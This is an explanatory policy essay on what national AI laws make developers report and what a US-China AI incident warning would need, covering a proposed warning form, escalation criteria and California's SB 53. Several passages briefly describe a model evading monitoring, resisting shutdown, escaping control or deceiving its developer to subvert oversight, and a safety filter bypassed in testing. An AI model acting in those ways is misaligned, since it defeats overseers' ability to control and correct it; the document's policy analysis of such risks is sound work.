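# What national AI laws make developers report, and what a warning between states would need

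## How a warning between governments depends on what companies must report at home

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of them. Some can now do things that worry governments, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone work towards a biological weapon. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks online by itself) can also run on a server in one country and do damage in another. Governments have therefore become interested in interstate warnings, in which one government tells another that an AI system has reached a dangerous capability or is causing danger abroad.

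In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents. Either government could share only what it knows, and most of what it knows about a company's model comes from the company, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### How a developer finds a dangerous capability

The developer is usually the first to learn that a model has a dangerous ability. Several large developers have a safety framework, a document in which the company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model could enable severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a person with basic training in biology real help towards making a weapon, and another might be the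 ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended network without human help.

During training and again before release, staff set the model tasks that stand in for the harmful act. They use question sets from specialists, simulated networks for the model to attack, and sometimes trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. They often run these tests with the model's safeguards off and extra software tools attached, to find out what the model can do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Outside evaluators may repeat some of these tests.

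A model that breaks into the simulated network can break into that network, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Test results may also differ from performance in practice, since a model can answer every written question about a pathogen and still be of little use in a laboratory. So a developer may conclude only that it cannot rule the capability out. The term "crossing" covers both that finding and a finding that the model has reached the threshold. A company may have either finding before the public has heard of the model and before the model has harmed anyone.

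### Why the government may not know

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other civilian body in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. But *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society briefing from before the September agreement, stresses that all these arrangements are voluntary and that CAISI has no control over a model's release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers, but does not require them, to give the government up to 30 days' access before release for classified tests of cyber ability.

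As a result, the US government's knowledge is uneven. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has worked with the national laboratories to assess, in a Top Secret setting, the risk that Anthropic's models could help nuclear or radiological weapons spread. Officials may therefore know a good deal about this risk from one company's models and much less about it from another's.

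The Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can test a model have no power to require tests, and the agencies with that power lack people who can run them. It finds a similar gap in China, where many ministries share responsibility for AI policy and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, confirmed the American gap in early October when he said that the government's model reviews are currently voluntary, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. The administration reserves the right, he said, to step in if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns, but it would first have to know about those concerns.

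Companies already pass such findings to one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share safety information. One of the agreement's three categories is "capabilities of concern", which covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber ability and model autonomy. The Forum said in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that it was still exploring how to share with governments. A developer may choose to brief officials on a new capability, which the Forum describes as a normal use of voluntary sharing.

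### Four things a law can collect

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network unaided. Nobody has used it to do so yet. What the government learns depends on what the law requires the developer to report.

It might collect a figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb puts this at

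C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes to about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer can work this out before training starts, which makes the figure handy for deciding which companies a law covers. It is a poor guide to danger. Two models with the same compute can differ a lot in ability, because their data and training methods differ. In the March case, officials would know that somebody had trained a very large model.

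A law can instead require the company to file its safety framework. Officials would then know what the company had promised to test for and what thresholds it had set. This is useful because companies set thresholds differently, and a word like "high" means little without the company's definition. But the framework is a plan that the company would have filed before the March tests, so officials would not learn from it that a model had reached the threshold.

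Incident reporting is the most discussed kind of reporting duty. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as reactive, meaning that a company must formally notify an authority when a specific event meets a legal definition. In March there has been no break-in, so the company has nothing to report unless the statute counts a test result as an event. The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers make serious reports harder to spot and discourage candour. Its members have an interest in a narrow duty because they are the companies that would have to file, but their concern about too many reports is still fair.

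The last possibility is a summary of assessed risk, in which the developer states what it tested, what it found, how dangerous it judges the model to be and what safeguards it has added. This is the only one of the four sure to contain the March finding, provided the reporting duty covers unreleased models. A government would also look there for most of what a useful warning needs: the capability threshold crossed, the confidence behind the finding, the domains affected and the state of the safeguards. But the company is judging its own product, and a summary due at release or at the end of a quarter may arrive long after the tests.

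### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to their being staffed by generalist diplomats and White House officials, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

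The present channel began as an American proposal, which Bessent put to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks ran until 23 September as part of the trade negotiations. China's Ministry of Commerce said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead an AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House announced the result late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

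The dialogue between the US and China is a series of meetings about the risks and benefits of AI, while the channel is meant to carry messages when something goes wrong. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' wording one after the other, and the passages nearly match. The American text refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents" instead. The next meeting of the dialogue is due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese text.

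Neither passage defines an incident, lists what a notification should include, or names an office that would send or answer one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the first two gaps within hours. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, raised the third in an AFP report published by The Straits Times as *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He asked who "sits at each end", and whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. The governments had agreed to have a channel but apparently not on how to use it. A week after the summit, in the interview that Brown reported, Bessent was still describing a notification process as something he planned to propose.

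An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls the arrangement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It has no enforcement or verification. Cold War precedents include the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to create in 1987. In 2013 they expanded the centres' role to cover cyber crises.

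Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. He spoke of a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "serious", which appears in neither of the September passages, implies that some incidents would fall below the threshold for an alert, but does not define that threshold.

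Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, with the channel on the agenda. The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The White House had not published a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when they would come, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This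 understanding does not concern how the channel would work, and the American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it.

The Taiwanese outlet udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the China-US AI dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place, or whether it settled what counts as an incident.

### Why the channel needs reporting at home

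Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to set up rules at home under which large AI developers report serious incidents. The two sides could then settle how grave an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably also need technical staff for the job.

The order matters because governments depend on domestic reports to know when an agreed trigger has been met. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would then need to make companies report such access even if the agent damaged nothing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, for example when an AI system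 attacks a hospital's network by accident and puts the hospital out of action. A domestic law that requires reports only of harmful events would be enough for Chan's trigger but not for Triolo's. Neither trigger would prompt a warning about the model from the March example, and it is disputed whether governments should notify each other of capabilities at all.

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists also argues that copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for AI is pointless unless states regulate the companies that develop it. The nuclear centres send short, formatted notifications around the clock. A state notifying its rival about its weapons already had the information it needed, because it owned the weapons and understood what it was reporting. Frontier models, however, belong to companies. American companies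 are free to withhold a model from government review, and some of the recent intrusions by AI agents came to light only because the companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed also worries that a format built for messages between states draws attention away from the developer whose failure caused the trouble.

The Chinese side has also expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom ThePrint quotes. The administration's main answer so far is an accord with six technology companies. They have promised to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. An auditor may well learn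 of a crossing, but that does not ensure that an official who could warn Beijing will learn of it too.

A warning channel between governments is probably still of some use when companies don't have to report at home. Governments can also learn of dangers through voluntary testing, their intelligence services and complaints from victims, and a company in trouble may decide that it is safer to speak up. Any of these could lead to a real warning, but they can't make the absence of one informative. If companies must report, and mostly comply, the absence of a warning is some evidence that the other government has heard of nothing serious. If reporting is voluntary, it could equally mean that there is no danger or that a company has kept a finding to itself, and officials in the receiving government may not know which.

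## What a warning to another state would have to contain

Governments already warn one another about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and missile launches, and they have written down what each kind of warning should include. The US-China channel has no such list yet. A form for AI warnings can copy much from the older rules, but some items need replacing because an AI capability is harder to describe than a leaking reactor.

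### Nuclear accidents

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another state. It covers private companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as state-owned plants.

The state must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk what kind of accident has happened, when and where, and then promptly send the details listed in Article 5. The table lists these details beside the nearest equivalents for a model's capability.

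| Article 5 asks for | Nearest equivalent for an AI capability |
|---|---|
| (a) Time, exact location and nature of the accident | Date of the finding and what the model can do |
| (b) Facility or activity involved | Developer and model |
| (c) Assumed or established cause, and foreseeable development | What produced the ability (a new training run, better tools) and whether more people will soon have access |
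| (d) Character of the release: form, quantity, composition, height | None, unless someone has stolen or published the model |
| (e) Current and forecast weather and water conditions | Release plans, and how close other developers are |
| (f) Results of environmental monitoring | Test results and signs of misuse |
| (g) Protective measures outside the plant, taken or planned | Fixes for the software that the model can attack |
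| (h) Predicted behaviour of the release over time | When the ability is likely to become widely available |

Article 5 requires a state to report only what it knows at the time, and the cause it reports can be assumed or established. A government can therefore send a partial message within hours and correct it later. But under a similar rule for AI, a government whose companies tell it little could send a nearly empty form and still comply.

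Several of the items concern the future, because a neighbouring country needs to know where the fallout will go. For AI, the closest equivalent to a weather forecast is the developer's release schedule. Officials abroad would want to know whether a model that can break into networks will stay inside the company for six months or go on sale next week.

The protective measures in item (g) are those taken outside the plant, such as an evacuation. A neighbouring state can use this information to decide whether to take the same measures on its side of the border. A developer might similarly tell software makers about the flaws its model has found, so that they can fix them before the model's release. The receiving government would also want to know what the developer has done inside the company, since a model that only 50 employees can use calls for a different response from one that anybody can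 use.

The state must also send further information "at appropriate intervals", up to and including the end of the emergency. It must answer follow-up questions promptly where it reasonably can, and keep a contact point available at all times. These duties would matter at least as much for AI because a warning can become outdated, for example when a company releases a model that only its staff could use at the time of the warning.

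The comparison with a reactor fails in three ways. First, a capability has no single location. The same model can run in data centres in several countries and serve users in a hundred more, so it is hard to say which states are at risk. In a nuclear accident, they can be identified with a map and a wind forecast. Second, there may have been no release, because a developer can find the capability in a test while the model is still inside the company. Third, there is no agreed unit for measuring a capability. A becquerel is the same amount of radioactivity at any reactor, but neither the companies' own levels nor training compute provides such a consistent measure of capability.

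### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are binding rules under which states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The current text, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

Annex 2 tells a government whether to report. An unusual case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification, even if there is only one. For other events, officials answer four questions:

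- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification. The impact can count as serious before many people are ill, because the guidance covers an event's potential impact and notes that an event may pose a significant risk with few or no human cases. A similar test for AI would probably require notification in the March example, before any break-in, once the unreleased model had learned to break into a well-defended network. The potential impact is serious, and the finding is unusual if no earlier model could do this.

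Under Article 6, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event and include any health measures it has taken. Under the regulations, a country should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a notification can arrive three days after the report reached the national authorities and still be on time.

After that it has to keep sending what it knows: case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, the number of cases and deaths, the conditions affecting the spread, and any help it needs. A case definition states which patients count as cases. Without one, officials abroad could not tell whether "40 cases" meant 40 positive laboratory tests or 40 people with a cough.

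The regulations also cover uncertain cases. Under Article 7, a state that has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event, whatever its origin, that could become an international emergency must share all relevant information with WHO. Under Article 8, a state that knows too little to answer the four questions should still keep WHO informed and consult it. (Before the latest amendments, the wording was "may" rather than "should".) In Britain, the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* similarly gives officials 24 hours from confirmation to report a listed disease, but lets them discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before the laboratory has confirmed it. An AI developer that cannot rule out a capability is in much the same position as a doctor who suspects smallpox.

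WHO can also start the exchange. If it hears of an outbreak from another source, it asks the state concerned, which must reply within 24 hours. An AI channel could use the same rule when one government notices an intrusion and suspects that an agent from the other country is behind it.

A laboratory can confirm smallpox with a standard test, and officials can then count the cases, but there is no standard test for dangerous cyber ability in an AI model. The International Health Regulations also depend on WHO, which receives the reports, can seek verification and usually keeps early information from other states until certain conditions are met. A warning between Washington and Beijing would go directly from one government to the other, with no third party to check the claim or keep it confidential.

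### Missile launches

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine messages and have no role in managing crises. Their 1987 founding agreement required the two sides to agree in advance on the scope and format of the information (State Department, Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). Messages are confidential unless both sides decide otherwise.

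A launch notice shows how short such a message can be. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives the planned date, launch area and area of impact at least 24 hours ahead, according to the magazine Russian Life (2009). Messages on other subjects took more work to agree. *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, reports that the two governments settled on more than three dozen message formats for the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. They worked out most of these in technical talks and a meeting of the centres' directors in the spring of 1988.

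Fixed formats save time because nobody has to negotiate the wording. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe the notices as in effect preauthorised, so staff can send one without asking a senior official to pick up the phone. They expect Beijing to find this change difficult because it is not used to routine communication without constant oversight from above. Al-Sayed, who is otherwise doubtful about the model, thinks short formatted messages on AI might at least force governments to work out technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

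The centres can also carry messages that don't follow a set format. On 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down, the State Department used its centre to tell Russia that American forces had moved to a higher alert. The message said the alert was "not directed at Russia" and was a response to the emergency. A government reporting a powerful new cyber capability may need to add a similar sentence, since the other side could read the report as a threat.

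Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a launch from Norway in 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to fire a research rocket. The notice was apparently adequate, but for unknown reasons it never reached the Defence Ministry. Russian radar picked up the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov assume that a notice through the Russian centre would have prevented this. That seems plausible, because the centre is inside the Defence Ministry, but nobody can test it.

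According to figures provided by the American centre, it sent or received nearly 12,900 notifications from 2017 to 2022 under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and 26 on cybersecurity. The treaty specified exactly which events required a message. There may have been few cyber notifications only because few incidents qualified, but a US-China channel that never defines an incident could easily carry just as few.

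A launch is also much easier to report than a capability. The receiving state can use its own satellites and radar to check a launch notice, but it can't check a company's test result without access to the model.

### The warning form

The form below takes its two-step reporting, updates and partial answers from the nuclear convention, its requirement for evidence from the health regulations, and its fixed fields from the risk reduction centres. The first four rows are its core, and the entries describe an invented model like the one in the March example.

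| Item | Useless entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability crossed | The model has reached the company's High level for cyber. | Starting from the public internet, the model took full control of a simulated company network with up-to-date defences. It had no human help. It failed on a simulated power-station network. Finding of 12 March. |
| Confidence | The company has moderate confidence. | Shown: 4 successes in 20 attempts, with safeguards off, standard hacking tools and ten hours per attempt. A government institute repeated the test and had 3 successes in 20. |
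| Affected domains | Cyber, with possible global impact. | Cyber: office networks running two common remote-access products, which hospitals in both countries use. Biological: tested, below the threshold. Loss of control: not tested. |
| Mitigation status | The company has robust safeguards. | 140 employees have access and no outsiders do. The weights are in one data centre, with no sign of theft. A filter blocks hacking requests, but testers got past it in 2 of 50 tries. Limited release planned for 10 May; next review 28 April. |
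| Sender, time and update number | US government, March. | Duty office of the national centre, with a number that answers at any hour. Sent 14 March, 09:00 UTC. Message 1; next update by 29 April. |

**Capability crossed** means a task that the model can do, and the conditions under which it did the task or might be able to do it. The entry describes what the model started with, which tools it used and how much a person helped. The sender can add the company's name for the capability level if it also gives the definition. The hardest related task that the model failed is also useful, because it shows roughly where the ability stops.

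The receiving government takes this entry to its own specialists. They can ask whether the same attack would work on their networks, build a similar test, and try it on models from their own companies, which they couldn't do if the warning gave only the word "high". The sender should leave out the method. A defender needs to know that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but doesn't need the commands it used. For biological weapons, even the name of the difficult step may be too much to include.

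To convey its **confidence**, the sender would have to say whether testers have shown the capability or have merely been unable to rule it out. It would also have to report the number of attempts and successes, how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability, and whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the result.

The number of attempts matters most when the model failed. If it has a probability p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is

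(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one series out of twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures rule out very little. A hundred straight failures are much better evidence, but they are still compatible with a success rate of about 3%. An attacker who could try a hundred times with a model like that would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) if no failed attempt alerted the defenders, though in practice some would.

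The figures also mean little unless the receiver knows how the testers produced them. A failure after an hour with a basic set-up is much weaker evidence than a failure after weeks of work by specialists.

The receiving government uses the entry on how certain the capability is to decide how much to spend on a response. Confirmation by an outside institute might justify an emergency order to update hospital networks. If the developer just can't rule the capability out, officials might ask what further tests the developer has planned and start checking their most exposed systems in the meantime.

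**Affected domains** covers cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Loss of control means that a model or agent acts outside its developer's control, for example by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. For each domain, the sender says whether the model has reached the threshold, stayed below it or not been tested, because a blank could mean any of the three. Officials also need this entry to send the warning to the right people. A cyber warning sent to the health ministry could fail to reach those who need it, as happened with the Norwegian notice.

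The sender also lists the states whose systems are exposed. Under the nuclear convention, the accident's location largely indicates which states those are. For AI, exposure depends on who uses the vulnerable software and where people can access the model. If the danger extends well beyond the two countries on the channel, other governments need the warning too.

**Mitigation status** covers who can use the model, how well the developer protects the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which safeguards it has added and when it will next review them. The receiver needs this information to judge how long it has to prepare. If only employees have access, the main dangers are theft, misuse by an insider and an accident during testing. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. The warning would also have to include how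 well the safeguards held up when testers attacked them, because a list of safeguards doesn't show whether they work. With the review date, the receiver knows when to expect news and can ask if none comes.

The last row is administrative, but in an emergency people would quickly notice if it were missing. The sender is an office that can answer questions. Comparing the time of the message with the date of the finding shows how old the information is. The update number shows which message is the latest, and a final update closes the matter. The sender can mark parts of the message as confidential, as the nuclear convention allows, but should do so sparingly because the receiver may have to pass the warning to the private companies that run the exposed systems.

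Governments can use the same form when an AI system is already causing danger abroad. The capability entry then describes what the system did, and the confidence entry gives the evidence that an AI system was responsible and the evidence for where it came from. The domains entry lists the systems the AI reached. The sender reports whether anyone has stopped the AI under mitigation status.

### When to send one

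The form does not specify which incidents should prompt a government to fill it in. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It reduces 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and older warning systems to eight criteria. An official works through these in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate", if the incident needs international coordination; "alert", if other countries should have the information or need support; and "discard".

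1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure is that?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control? If so, escalate at once, without waiting for harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
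5. What kind of harm has it done, and does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Will irreversible damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion follows the health regulations' list of diseases that states must always report. Gomez and colleagues propose acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but not what the thief does with them.

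The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents. They classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The method worked well for sudden events where AI's role was clear, such as a campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries.

The framework worked less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, users of xAI's Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image scored 2 or 3 for severity, so the case reached "escalate" only because the fourth criterion groups related incidents. Even then, when the researchers applied their scale strictly, no single category of harm reached level 4, and the scale has no way to add categories together, so the result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. The psychological harm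 chatbots do to users raised the same problem. It is also continuous and worldwide, so it always meets the cross-border criteria. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and escalating when the rate or severity rises unusually, as banks do with fraud losses, but there is no agreement on what to measure.

An alleged ricin plot in India was classified as "discard" because investigators hadn't confirmed that the accused used AI. This looks like a weakness, because the health regulations would have a government consult others while the facts were still unclear, and the first criterion allows for degrees of confidence. An "alert" with a low-confidence entry would have had little downside.

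Ten incidents are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some of them differently. They also had no independent list of right answers to compare the results with. The exercise is therefore better evidence of where such criteria fail than of how often they work. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account by Gomez and Machado, recommends that governments run similar exercises and agree on measurable substitutes for vague legal terms before an incident happens.

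The framework has a larger gap for capabilities, because the researchers designed it for incidents. They recognise that a developer's tests may reveal a danger before release, but say that escalation becomes a question when someone observes the danger in actual use. The March model would therefore probably not trigger escalation, since it has harmed nobody and the third criterion's list doesn't include the ability to break into networks. Governments that want warnings about capabilities would need another trigger. They could agree in advance on a short list of tasks, as the health regulations name four diseases, and send the form whenever a developer finds that a model can do one of the tasks or can't rule it out.

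## State laws in the United States: California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers report on the safety of their models. California passed the first, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois copied its main definitions almost word for word, so California's text largely determines what all three states can learn about a model.

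### Which developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses computing power and revenue to decide who must report. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (extra rounds of training that adjust an existing model). A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

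The model from the first section, with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would put it just over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it would take 9 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law, unless later training added more than another 10²⁵. Testers could get the same alarming result from either version. The Legislature partly conceded this in its findings, where it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation.

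Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state. Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

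### Which risks count as catastrophic

Almost every duty in SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

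- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

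The cyber item is narrower than the weapons item. The weapons item covers a model that helps a person build a biological weapon, but the cyber item covers a model that helps a person attack a network only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that used a model to work ten times faster, while directing it closely, would seem to fall outside the cyber item. The model in the March example fits better because it broke into the network unaided, provided the developer thinks such an attack could cause a billion dollars of damage.

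The threshold also applies to a "single incident", so a thousand separate extortion attacks that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage without any of them coming near it. Gomez and colleagues had the same difficulty with harm that builds up from many small cases.

### What a large developer publishes

California law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", that covers ten topics. The company must describe how it defines and assesses the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. It must also cover its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to critical safety incidents and the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

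Under California's SB 53, each developer sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The plain-language summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* likewise puts "approaches" in quotation marks because the statute only requires a company to describe how it approaches each topic. One developer could set its biological threshold at the point where a model gives real help to a beginner, another at the point where it gives real help to a trained scientist, and both would comply.

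A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so if it promised in its framework to tell California whenever a model reached a threshold, it would have to keep that promise. But no company has to make such a promise, and one that did could later remove it, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a company must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. The report also gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Developers can put all of this in a system card,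 the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model.

SB 53 also lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require them to send the full text to the state.

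### What the state receives in confidence

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, receives two kinds of document. It runs a secure portal for both, according to its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Large developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the Office in writing.

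The other is the report of a critical safety incident. The California Legislature gave that term four limbs, and three of them require harm.

| Event | Harm required | Example that probably falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury | A spy agency steals the weights and hasn't used them yet |
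| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it | An unsupervised cyberattack that costs a hospital group $20 million |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | An agent escapes and wipes data on other companies' servers |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | A model gets past the controls without deceiving anyone |

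The statute doesn't specify whether the harm in the second row must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. Those figures define the risk, so it would be odd to say the risk had materialised when the damage was far smaller, but a cautious company might report the smaller harm anyway.

The deception provision also requires that the behaviour occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A company that tests whether its model will deceive it therefore doesn't have to report deception during that test. If the model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking ability, the exemption doesn't seem to apply.

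The first row, on the theft of model weights, is the most surprising. Gomez and colleagues would escalate a theft at once, but California does not require the developer to report it as an incident until somebody is hurt, and by then the thief may have had the model for months.

A developer must report an incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police or a public safety agency instead of the Office. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so imminent danger from a newly discovered capability doesn't trigger it.

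The report form must ask for four things:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A company can complete this form without giving the model's capability level, any test results or the status of the safeguards. It may file an amended report if it learns more, whereas the nuclear convention requires states to keep sending updates.

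### A crossing is not an incident

In SB 53's findings, the Legislature explains that prompt incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Yet none of the four categories of reportable incident mentions a capability. The law requires a large developer to publish its capability thresholds, but not to tell the state when a model crosses one.

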